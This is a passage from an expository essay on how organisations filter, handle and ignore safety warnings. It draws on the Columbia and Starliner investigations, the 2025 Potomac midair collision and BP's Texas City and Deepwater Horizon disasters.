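Filtering saves leaders' time. According to Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999), Downs noted that an official can effectively hear from fewer people when the average message is longer. Barndt wanted managers to receive more of the important information but saw no harm in subordinates withholding the rest.

Handing problems to the right people also has measurable benefits. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard used data on the earnings and organisation of US lawyers to estimate that working in hierarchies raises lawyers' output by at least 30%. The estimate depends on their model and concerns legal work, but an organisation that abolished its middle levels to hear more warnings would probably lose something valuable.

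Loosening the filter also has a drawback, because more false alarms reach the top. Suppose the company told its managers to pass reports on more freely, and each level then forwarded 95% of the serious ones and 40% of the harmless ones. The chief executive would receive about 8.6 serious reports and 63 harmless ones. Compared with the original arrangement, he would read 16 extra false alarms for each extra serious case. That is well worth it if each false alarm takes an hour to dismiss and a serious case could kill someone, but perhaps not if each false alarm stops production for a day.

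The independent second channel brings him only about three false alarms for each extra serious case. But its staff have to read 1,000 reports at the first level, 206 at the second and 46 at the third, so most of the extra work falls on people below him. A company could avoid much of this work by giving the second channel only certain kinds of report, such as those involving a failed barrier, if it can identify them reliably.

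Getting a warning to leaders doesn't help if nobody is responsible for acting on it. Brookings' *Big Bureaucracy* describes how the top ranks of the US Department of Energy grew from 10 layers at its founding to 18 by 1998, when newspapers reported suspected espionage at Los Alamos. If each of the 18 layers had lost a fifth of the warnings it received, only about 2% would have got through. Yet according to Brookings, "half of Washington" had already heard about the laboratory's vulnerabilities. This calculation exaggerates the loss in a case like this because warnings can travel by several routes and skip levels. Brookings argues that the difficulty in such organisations is often finding anyone to hold accountable.

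## What happens to urgent objections before a decision

An objection to something planned for tomorrow is more urgent than most near-miss reports, which can wait a week. The objector has to find someone with the authority to stop or change the plan and convince them before the deadline. That person has often already promised others that they will meet the deadline.

How hard it is to stop a decision with an urgent objection depends on which side has to prove its case. In a hypothetical launch, an engineer puts the risk of a fatal failure at 5%. If the launch goes ahead unless someone shows that failure is more likely than not, this estimate is far too low to stop it. The same estimate would stop the launch if someone first had to show that the risk was below 1%. Early evidence about an unfamiliar problem often falls between these two standards, as it did for the engineers who opposed Challenger's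 launch, and the side that has to prove its case then loses.

More data could settle the matter, but often only a senior manager can order the test or photograph that would provide it. If the manager wants proof of danger first, the objector cannot get the data that might prove it.

### Columbia and the foam

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the next 16 days through emails, logs and transcripts. Engineers reviewing film noticed the strike the day after launch. They had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent, but none of their cameras had a clear view of the impact.

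Managers were used to foam strikes. The original design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris, and the shuttle's heat shield only had to withstand very light impacts. Yet after Columbia's first flight in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. Over the life of the programme, shuttles came back with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. As shuttles kept landing safely, NASA and its contractors came to treat foam strikes as a "turnaround" issue, meaning a repair job to finish before the next flight.

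NASA also confused two official categories. An "accepted risk" was a known threat that NASA could not completely eliminate, while "no safety-of-flight issue" meant no threat to the crew or vehicle. After a large foam loss in 1992, one NASA office classified the problem as an accepted risk and another classified it as no safety-of-flight issue.

In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters. NASA's film analysts recommended classing this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have obliged someone to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers had given that classification to every earlier foam loss they knew of from that spot. This time they refused and asked for an explanation instead, with a deadline that later slipped until after Columbia's flight.

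NASA's managers were short of time because the agency had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, which required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team for Columbia's flight, also had a senior role in preparing the next one, which a serious foam problem would delay. During the mission she looked up the argument that had allowed flights to continue after the foam loss in October, and told her boss by email that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that most of her questions about the foam concerned the next launch rather than the shuttle already in orbit.

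### Three requests for pictures

The US military had equipment that might have photographed the wing in orbit. People at NASA and its contractor United Space Alliance made three separate requests for the military's help.

| Day of flight | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bob Page, head of the film analysts | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager | Hale asked a defence official on day 7 to start planning. NASA cancelled the work that morning. |
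| 6 | Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin phoned a defence office to ask what it would take. The same cancellation ended this too. |
| 6 | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, manager of the shuttle engineering office | Shack replied on day 7 that the programme was not asking for outside help. |

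When Ham heard that the military was involved, she tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures. She asked several managers, but none knew of an official request. She did not ask the damage assessment team, and later said she had not known that its members wanted pictures. NASA made and withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes.

Rocha's team took the refusal as a final answer to its own request, not realising that it was partly a response to other people's. A manager at United Space Alliance told Rocha's co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. The team needed pictures to assess the damage, but had to show that the damage was bad before it could get them. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", but printed it and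 showed it to a colleague instead of sending it. He said afterwards that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

The team also had no manager responsible for it. Under NASA's procedures it should have become a "Tiger Team", with set responsibilities and a place under the shuttle programme's managers, but nobody gave it that status. With little guidance from those managers, the team sent its request for pictures through Rocha's engineering department, so managers saw it as something the engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed. Going to the safety staff would probably not have helped, because when someone raised the pictures with NASA's most senior safety official, the official left the matter to the shuttle's managers.

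Managers refused to have the wing photographed because turning the shuttle to expose it would interrupt experiments, and because they remembered earlier pictures as poor. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know the military's imaging capabilities, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no evidence that anyone had tried to find out how good the pictures would be or what they would cost.

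Ham also believed that nothing could be done about any damage. The board disagreed, and described a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home. Even a small chance of success would have justified taking the pictures, though the engineers' evidence may have been too weak to justify an emergency. If, for example, there was a 1% chance that the damage was fatal, an 80% chance that pictures would reveal it and a 50% chance that a rescue would then work, the pictures would have had one chance in 250 of saving seven people, which seems well worth a few hours of lost experiments.

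Ham's team had already decided that the strike was not a safety issue, so when a senior official at headquarters accepted another offer of military pictures on day 14, it was only at low priority, and nobody took any pictures.

### From a crowded briefing to a repair job

Without pictures, engineers estimated the damage using a program called Crater, which predicts how deep debris will cut into a tile. Its developers had tested it on pieces of up to three cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted a gouge deeper than the tile itself. The engineers discounted this because the program had overestimated damage in tests and didn't account for the tile's tougher lower layer. But the tests had used only small pieces, so nobody knew whether it would also overestimate the damage from a large one.

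A similar formula, based on tests with ice, suggested that debris could break through the carbon panels on the wing's front edge if it struck at more than 15 degrees. On one possible path, the foam would have hit those panels at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that the foam would not get through because it was less dense than ice.

On the morning of 24 January, so many engineers came to hear the team's findings that some had to stand in the hallway. The team stressed that it did not know where the foam had hit and that it had used Crater far outside the model's tested range, but concluded that its analysis had not shown a danger to the flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, badly constructed slides played down these uncertainties. Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data, later analysed one of them. According to its title, the test data indicated "conservatism",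 and the enormous difference in size between the foam and the test pieces appeared only at the bottom.

Ham's team never saw the slides. Don McCormack, who had attended the briefing, summarised it aloud an hour later. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but said that nobody had found a safety-of-flight issue. Ham asked whether it would be "a turnaround issue only", and McCormack said that was right. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes did not mention the foam. Two days later Rocha complained that Ham had been left thinking the analysis was finished, when the analysts had still been working on a serious case.

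On 27 January, Rocha and several colleagues told a manager that they agreed there was no safety-of-flight issue. Most of the structural engineers still wanted pictures, but had given up trying to show that the pictures were mandatory. Managers had accepted a reassuring conclusion without asking how much guesswork it had required, rather than overruling a warning from the engineers that Columbia was in danger.

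Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. Managers said afterwards that engineers with safety concerns had been obliged to raise them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that managers had at least as great an obligation to give engineers ways to do so. Members of the damage assessment team had feared ridicule if they pressed their concerns. The board concluded that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam strike.

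### Starliner's thrusters

In 2024, NASA had a similar argument about Boeing's Starliner capsule and had months to settle it. NASA had hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the space station so that it would still have one spacecraft if the other could not fly. SpaceX's Crew Dragon began carrying crews in 2020.

Starliner had thruster failures on both of its uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. Tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said that investigations of the two flights had often stopped short of the direct cause or had "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly", Aerospace America reported. He added that they had sometimes identified the wrong cause.

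NASA accepted the thruster risk for the first crewed flight and launched Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on 5 June 2024. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the investigation report NASA released in February 2026, in which investigators found that NASA had accepted the risk without resolving the heat problem and had mischaracterised how serious it was.

As Starliner approached the station the next day, five of its 28 thrusters failed, according to Payload. Starliner could no longer move forward and had only limited control over which way it pointed. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. The investigators praised the decision to dock, because backing away for another attempt or returning to Earth immediately could have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew at greater risk. NASA had had years to deal with the problem that caused the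 emergency.

For the next three months, NASA and Boeing argued about whether Wilmore and Williams could safely come home in Starliner. An independent team later interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers. Some felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Some thought optimistic managers at NASA and Boeing were lobbying for the spacecraft, and one person said opposing them felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Others described yelling in meetings. Because the meetings had no published agenda, people went to all of them in case NASA made the decision at one. Technical teams complained that they had too little time to study the data. Scientific American's *NASA says a litany of failures led to 2024 Boeing Starliner astronaut* adds that staff from outside Boeing and the crew programme felt particularly excluded.

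These are people's recollections of a bitter dispute, and the investigators also found that crew safety was the main subject of discussion throughout. The cautious side won, and NASA sent Starliner home empty that September. The astronauts returned on a Crew Dragon in March 2025. The people who doubted Starliner had advantages that Rocha's team lacked. NASA ordered thruster tests on the ground, the capsule was safely docked while engineers studied the results, and the crew had another way home.

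Starliner landed safely without a crew, but a thruster in the crew module failed during the descent, leaving only one to control movement in one direction. If that one had also failed, anyone on board would have died. The safe landing therefore doesn't show that it was too cautious to keep the crew off the spacecraft.

Several things had created pressure to keep Starliner going. In its statement on the report, NASA admitted that its wish to have two companies carrying astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the flight. The investigators listed this among the root causes, along with NASA's hands-off management of the contract and inadequate systems engineering at Boeing. Launch dates had also slipped repeatedly. In 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, the planned launch was less than six months away.

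Boeing did not take part in NASA's press conference. In a statement quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), the company thanked NASA for a thorough investigation and said it had made "substantial progress" on the technical problems and "significant cultural changes" in line with the findings. At the time, the root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown.

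### The cost of not calling it a mishap

NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, only when it released the report 20 months after the docking. A crewed flight can qualify by causing at least $2 million in damage or by unexpectedly departing from controlled flight. Isaacman put the cost at about 100 times that threshold. The category includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia, but also a recent wheels-up landing by a NASA research plane in which nobody was hurt.

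The delay affected decisions while the astronauts were still in orbit. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said that declaring a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had authority over the crew's return and how they would decide. NASA had already used the "close call" label for Starliner's first uncrewed flight.

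The investigators recommended the Type A classification partly so that the Starliner event would formally enter NASA's mishap databases. Without that classification, an engineer searching the databases for spacecraft that had lost control might not have found it, and the count of mishaps would have been one too low.

### The problem of hindsight

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement. Participants read about unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than those told nothing, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as though they did not know. An accident investigator also knows the outcome, and so may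 overestimate how obvious the danger was to Ham.

Roberta Wohlstetter found a related problem in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), her history of the Japanese attack on the US fleet in 1941. American officials had plenty of intelligence that pointed to the attack, but they had much more that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere, such as Southeast Asia or Siberia. She called the useful pieces signals and the rest noise. After the attack, historians could pick out the signals because they knew what to look for.

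Both problems apply to accident inquiries, which, like Turner's studies of disasters, seldom count the warnings that no disaster followed. Suppose one launch in 100 ends in disaster, and engineers make an urgent objection before 90% of the disasters. If they also object before 60% of the safe launches, a launch they object to has about a 1.5% chance of disaster, barely above the 1% for all launches. If they object before only 5% of the safe launches, the chance is about 15%. An inquiry may show how often engineers object before disasters, but a manager deciding whether to stop a launch also needs to know how often they object before safe launches.

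Some of the evidence about Columbia does not depend on knowing that the shuttle was lost. Dated emails show that engineers asked for pictures while it was still in orbit. The complaint that nobody checked what pictures would cost would also be fair if Columbia had landed safely. But the evidence that the foam itself was an obvious warning is weaker. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off the same part of the tank on seven flights, and the first six landed safely. In his email asking for pictures, Rocha recalled that NASA had received similar outside help in the early 1980s, when it was worried about missing tiles on shuttles that also landed safely.

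A safe landing does not prove that a warning was false. One of the six earlier foam losses caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history up to then. Anyone counting warnings therefore has to separate warnings about harmless conditions from warnings about dangerous ones that happened not to kill anybody. Inspecting the hardware afterwards can help, as it did with Challenger's O-rings.

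Estimates made before an accident are also free of hindsight. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback calculated that tile failure had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the loss of a shuttle on any given mission, and that debris accounted for roughly 40% of this risk. On those figures, a manager in 2003 could reasonably expect an average flight to survive its debris. But engineers had filmed an unusually large piece hitting Columbia's wing, so its flight was not an average one.

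The Starliner case avoids part of the problem because nobody died and the capsule landed intact. But the investigators knew that the capsule had lost control, and NASA investigated the flight for that reason rather than picking it at random from disputed launches.

To test whether urgent objections are useful warnings, researchers would need a record of every such objection over many launches, written before anyone knew the result. They could hide the outcomes from independent engineers and ask them to judge how serious each objection was and whether managers had dealt with it reasonably. They could then compare those judgements with what happened, including any hidden damage on flights that landed safely. If serious objections were much more common before accidents and dangerous near-misses than before uneventful flights, managers would have good reason to stop a launch for them. If they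 were about equally common, inquiries would be making the warnings look more useful than they were.

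## What happens to reports after they are filed

Few near-misses set off arguments like those over Columbia and Starliner. Usually someone files a report that requires no immediate decision, and it joins thousands of others in a database. In the years before a midair collision in Washington in January 2025, pilots, controllers and radar systems recorded many close encounters between planes and helicopters. These records did not lead to a change in the helicopter route on which the collision happened.

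On the evening of 29 January, an Army Black Hawk was flying south along the Potomac on Route 4, a helicopter path that ran beneath the approach to runway 33 at Reagan National Airport. A regional jet was about to land on that runway. Helicopters on that stretch were limited to 200 feet, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents. A helicopter at that height over the east bank would have passed about 75 feet below a plane on the normal glide path, and closer if it strayed towards the middle of the river. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people on board. The controller had twice approved the helicopter crew's request for visual separation, which makes a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft responsible for avoiding it.

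### Close encounters on record

The NTSB gathered what several systems had recorded about the airspace around the airport.

| Record | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, wider limit | October 2021 to December 2024 | Airliner and helicopter less than one nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 |
| Radar, closer limit | October 2021 to December 2024 | Airliner and helicopter less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 |
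| Pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | Close calls between planes and helicopters | 85 of 16,116 reports |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | Close calls between planes and helicopters | 26 of 520 reports |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | Close calls between planes and helicopters | 90 of 172,518 reports |

These figures should not be added together. The 15,214 radar encounters include the 85 closest ones, and the number of reports filed by pilots is also 85 only by coincidence. One event could produce a radar record, a pilot's report and a controller's report. The 520 voluntary reports from controllers cover more than 12 years and every kind of safety concern, and only 26 described a close call between a plane and a helicopter.

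Radar and pilot reports also measure different things. Radar gives distances but does not show whether the pilots had each other in sight, so many of the 15,214 encounters may have been routine. Pilots report only events that they noticed and thought worth reporting, so an encounter is missing from a pilot's reports if that pilot never noticed the helicopter.

Even two radar counts can differ. A separate system detected 348 encounters at 500 feet or less between planes and helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 from January 2018 to February 2025. If the 500 feet is measured in a straight line, a helicopter 450 feet directly below a plane would be among the 348 but in neither of the other radar counts. A helicopter 1,400 feet to one side and 100 feet lower would be among the 85 but not the 348. Price (2026) notes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the first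 official estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones.

The measures are more useful when compared with one another. From 2021 to 2024, airliners' collision-avoidance systems told pilots to change their climb or descent because of a helicopter 78 times, or 1.6 times a month. Pilots filed about 1.5 reports a month, and radar recorded 2.2 of the closest encounters a month. The definitions differ, so the rates may be similar partly by chance, but all three sources suggest a serious encounter every few weeks. In more than half of the 78 cases, the helicopter may have been above its altitude limit.

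Finding these warnings took some effort. About one in 190 of the pilots' reports was about a close call with a helicopter, compared with about one in 1,900 of the controllers' compulsory reports.

### 874 alerts and no near-misses

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, has a tool that scans radar data to pick out significant encounters between aircraft. It scores each encounter by how close the aircraft are, how close they are likely to get and how fast they are converging. If the score passes a set limit, the tool sends a report to a quality assurance team.

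From June 2022 to May 2025, it produced 874 reports for the area around the airport. Homendy, the board's chair, testified to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the FAA's air traffic branch classed none of them as near midair collisions. The count extends four months past the accident and apparently was not limited to helicopters. Some of the encounters were probably harmless, but it is hard to believe that all of them were, because pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period.

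The FAA defines a near midair collision as an incident in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and could collide, or in which a pilot reports a danger of collision. Reviewers could miss incidents that met either criterion. An FAA safety manager said that reviewers could disagree about whether a collision had been possible. Reviewers also did not normally search for voluntary reports, so they could overlook a pilot's account of the same event.

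Homendy's main criticism was that they looked largely at whether anyone had broken a rule. Under visual separation, two aircraft can come very close without anyone breaking a rule. A reviewer who checked only for compliance could look at dozens of such encounters, correctly find no violations, and never ask whether the route was safe.

In 2022 the FAA introduced a process for reviewing groups of encounters to find where safeguards were weak, but withdrew it for revision after three months. When the NTSB finished its report in January 2026, the FAA was using the process in a few areas and had no date for introducing it nationwide.

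### Who could see which records

PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, reviewed its pilots' reports and the instructions from its planes' collision-avoidance systems, but it could not see the FAA's radar counts. The shared industry figures it received were three to six months old. It had not identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters at the airport.

The Army had even less information, because it did not take part in the industry's data-sharing programme or ask the FAA for data, and it had no system for monitoring how its helicopters flew. Radar data from the 13 months up to the accident covered 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4, nearly half of which went above the altitude limit at least once. The Army's own near-miss database held 24 reports from more than five years, none from near the airport.

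Other helicopter operators often did not know they had been involved in a close call. When only one aircraft has a collision-avoidance system, only its crew gets a warning. The FAA had no established process for telling the other crew or its employer afterwards. The other aircraft also becomes harder to identify as time passes. Analysts later examined 366 collision-avoidance instructions from planes near the airport and could confidently identify the aircraft responsible in only 123 cases. Of those, 56 were helicopters, nearly all belonging to police forces or medical services. One operator changed its procedures after learning of its involvement, which suggests that telling operators can be useful, though this is only one case.

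Separate records partly explain why the airline and the Army missed the danger, but the FAA had access to most of the data and missed it too. Its national monitoring combined all the traffic at each airport, and Reagan National did not stand out. Planes there received 13.9 collision-avoidance instructions per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7. But collision-avoidance systems do not give these instructions below 900 feet during a descent, so this measure could not detect conflicts at the height where the two aircraft collided.

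### Proposals from the control tower

Controllers at the airport noticed a danger that did not show up in the national figures. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, some of them formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from the approach to runway 33. One member said the proposal went to the tower's manager, but did not know of any formal reply. Members said they raised it again in later years. One recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or "continuity of government operations". The NTSB found no documents recording the requests or any answers, so this part of the history is based on people's memories.

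In 2022 the group proposed marking three danger spots, or "hotspots", on the helicopter chart. One was the site of the 2013 near-collision and the 2025 collision. The FAA's charting office rejected the markings because hotspots were "associated with ground or surface movement" and did not fit the specification for that type of chart. The FAA did make the proposal's changes to helicopter zone boundaries, which the group had drawn up after noise complaints.

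The charting office had answered a question about what may appear on a chart. Under FAA rules, regional directors were responsible for deciding whether planes and helicopters were too close together. They had to approve changes to helicopter routes and review every chart once a year. The FAA could not produce records of any such review for the Washington chart.

Lost information explains only part of this. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to act on risks "known to management" among the factors contributing to the accident. The airport was also under pressure to handle more flights. Controllers took what they called a "make it work" approach, relying on pilots to keep themselves apart and sending some arrivals to runway 33 to create more space between planes. That relieved the main runway but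 put more planes above Route 4. Managers often resisted requests for fewer arrivals. A manager who wants to keep traffic moving may not act on a warning even if he understands it.

### Openness and fear in the same organisation

The NTSB's evidence on whether people felt free to report is mixed. Controllers knew how to use the voluntary system, which protects them from punishment for most honest mistakes, and said they were comfortable using it. The NTSB thought the 520 reports, about 40 a year, supported this, but that number is weak evidence unless we know how many events controllers could have reported.

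By contrast, a safety specialist who worked at the tower from 2018 to January 2022 said that planes often came closer together than the rules allowed, that most such events went unreported, and that managers discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". She said she suffered retaliation after repeatedly raising problems, and she would not speak to investigators until she had retired. Some other staff also feared retaliation.

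Both accounts may be accurate. Filing a confidential report is safer than repeatedly telling a manager that his tower has a problem. She had also left three years before the accident, and her experience may not have been typical.

The Army unit's pilots said they were comfortable raising concerns with their officers, so fear does not explain why they had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the accident. Investigators never learned the reason. The battalion's safety officer, who was also a pilot, spent about three-quarters of his safety time on ground and workplace hazards, which left little time to encourage or study reports. Psychological safety may make people willing to report, but they also need a reporting system they use and someone with time to read the reports.

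### From a report to a decision

A report is more likely to change something if a particular person is responsible for dealing with it. That person needs the authority to change whatever is dangerous, or direct access to someone who has that authority. At Reagan National, the quality assurance team had the alerts, the controllers had the local knowledge and the regional directors had authority over the routes, but no formal process brought these together.

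The owner also needs a measure that everyone involved uses. The NTSB argued that without one, it is difficult to compare airports or tell whether a risk is growing. An airline, an army and a regulator could each correctly report a different number for the same airspace.

A count also needs a limit that triggers action. The NTSB puts the average for encounters at 500 feet or less at 5.6 a month, or about 67 a year. If the FAA had required a review of any group of routes with 20 such encounters in a year, to use an invented limit, these routes would have reached it in less than four months at the average rate, and no reviewer would have had to decide that any one encounter was alarming. Choosing a real limit would require the same count for other airports, where 67 a year might be ordinary. Hindsight is a problem here too, because investigators counted encounters at this airport because of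 the collision.

Finally, the people who sent the report need an answer. If the FAA had told the controllers in writing that Route 4 had to stay for security reasons, they could have asked for another protection, such as closing the route whenever planes were landing on runway 33. The NTSB made that recommendation six weeks after the accident. A written refusal would also have left a record of who accepted the risk.

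### The response since the collision

The FAA immediately restricted helicopters around the airport, and in March 2025 it removed the section of Route 4 beside the runways from its charts. It later added cautionary areas to the helicopter chart, much as the controllers had suggested. According to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington*, the FAA cut the limit on arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, then raised it to 30 in January 2026. In May it said it no longer used visual separation between helicopters and planes near congested airports. An April 2025 analysis of helicopter routes at other US airports used the kind of radar data that the FAA had not routinely combined before the accident.

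The NTSB issued 50 recommendations in January 2026, 33 of them to the FAA. It asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and notify everyone involved while the data still exist. It also called for proof that the annual route reviews take place, an audit of how air traffic facilities share data, and an independent review of safety culture in the air traffic branch. None of the recommendations sets a number of encounters that would require a route change.

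These recommendations get more attention than the controllers' proposals did. Each one names an organisation that has to act, and The Air Current reports that recipients had 90 days to reply. The FAA's replies came out on the last day. The Army agreed, at least in intent, with all but one of the eight recommendations addressed to it, the exception being one about the structure of its safety organisation. In May, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a Senate subcommittee, "We can do better" (AIN, 2026).

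A prompt reply does not guarantee a change, though. In September, the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The French version, *Selon le NTSB américain, un tiers des réponses de la FAA*, explains that the board uses this label when an agency disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long. The main dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. The NTSB wants the FAA to require it in busy airspace and says the equipment could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. Bedford said in July that the FAA could proceed without Congress but would prefer guidance from lawmakers.

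Congress has not agreed on a safety bill. The Senate passed one unanimously in December 2025, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure in the House of Representatives. The House passed its own bill by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026, with sections on close encounters, notifying the people involved and reviewing safety culture. Negotiations were continuing in November, when the National Academies published a study that Congress had requested. AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* reports the study's finding that the FAA had not consistently used the safety information it had to spot new hazards or check whether its remedies worked. The chair of the study said the weaknesses had continued since the collision.

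## How a record of good outcomes makes leaders overconfident

Leaders of an organisation that makes little use of its near-miss reports still receive figures about safety. Most of these are lagging indicators, such as the number of injuries per 100 workers. They can be accurate without showing how close the organisation is to a disaster.

In 2004, BP's refinery in Texas City had the lowest injury rate in its history, about a third of the average for oil refineries. The rate did not include deaths, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), and three people had died in accidents at the refinery that year. In March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180.

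### What the injury rate at Texas City left out

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol overfilled one of its towers. At 1:04 p.m. the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The liquid forced open the relief valves, ran into a drum whose stack was open to the air, and shot out of the top of the stack. The vapour then exploded. Everyone who died was in or near office trailers close to the drum.

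Several kinds of precursor had been common at the refinery.

| Precursor | What the records contained |
|---|---|
| Fires and vapour clouds from the same drum and stack, 1994 to 2004 | There were eight. Managers investigated two as safety incidents, and three did not appear in any database. |
| Start-ups of the same tower in the previous five years | In 15 out of 19, the liquid rose above the range of the gauge. In eight, it stayed there for more than an hour. |
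| Escapes of hazardous material anywhere in the refinery | These rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. |
| Unfinished work on explosion and fire hazards | The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. |

These events affected the injury rate only if they hurt somebody. The rate mostly reflected what the oil industry calls personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls and cuts. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and large leaks. A refinery can improve personal safety by making people wear gloves and harnesses, but these don't fix a corroded pipe or a faulty gauge.

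BP's managers also had reasons to care more about injuries. Consultants who surveyed the refinery in late 2004 reported that personal safety counted for or against managers during their time in the job, while the results of neglecting equipment might appear "on someone else's watch". The refinery had nine plant managers in less than ten years. Bonuses had once depended partly on finishing process safety work. BP took that measure out of the formula in 2003, and the refinery's process safety manager said the completion rate had fallen since then.

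Some people at the refinery knew how dangerous it was. Its 2005 business plan warned that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months. The head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever" two days after the plan was dated and six days before the explosion. He had read the consultants' report and accepted its findings, so he knew about problems there.

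BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining said executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates had improved. This is unusually direct evidence that a lagging indicator changed a decision, although the vice-president gave this explanation after the disaster.

It is less clear how much the people at the top knew. The regular safety reports to BP's board and senior executives left out the refinery's three major accidents of 2004. Claims Journal (2007) quotes Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, as saying that BP's executives and directors "either did not get, or failed to respond to" process safety audits and risk information. Managers had shown the consultants' main findings to at least two senior refining executives in February 2005, so their failure was one of judgement rather than reporting.

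BP also appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel concluded that BP had reduced injuries significantly but had mistaken this for a sign that process safety was acceptable, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. The government made a similar mistake. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, OSHA concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. It had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

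### A celebration on the Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the well and exploded, killing 11 people. Visiting executives had been touring the rig, partly to celebrate its excellent injury rate, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016).

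Six weeks earlier, on 8 March, the same well had a near-miss. Fluid from the surrounding rock began to enter the well, an event drillers call a kick. A kick can become a blowout if the crew does not notice it and close the well in time. The crew did not notice this one for about 30 minutes, and the well gained 35 barrels before they brought it under control. Transocean considered any gain above 20 barrels "less than ideal", and in 2009 its crews had detected 84% of kicks before the gain passed that level.

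BP required staff to enter such events in its incident reporting system, but nobody did. The BP manager in charge of the well team later said he had not known about the requirement. BP studied the kick but concentrated on the geology rather than on why the crew had taken half an hour to notice it. In its report, Transocean attributed the kick to abnormal pressure in the rock and listed no corrective actions. After the blowout, the manager described the crew's response in March as "very poor".

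The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reports that both companies had earlier near-misses with lessons that could have helped at Macondo. Transocean had sent its crews advice after an incident on another rig, the Sedco 711. But the Chemical Safety Board found that this advice did not address why the Sedco crew had trusted a barrier despite evidence that it had failed, and that the version for US waters was more limited than the one for the North Sea.

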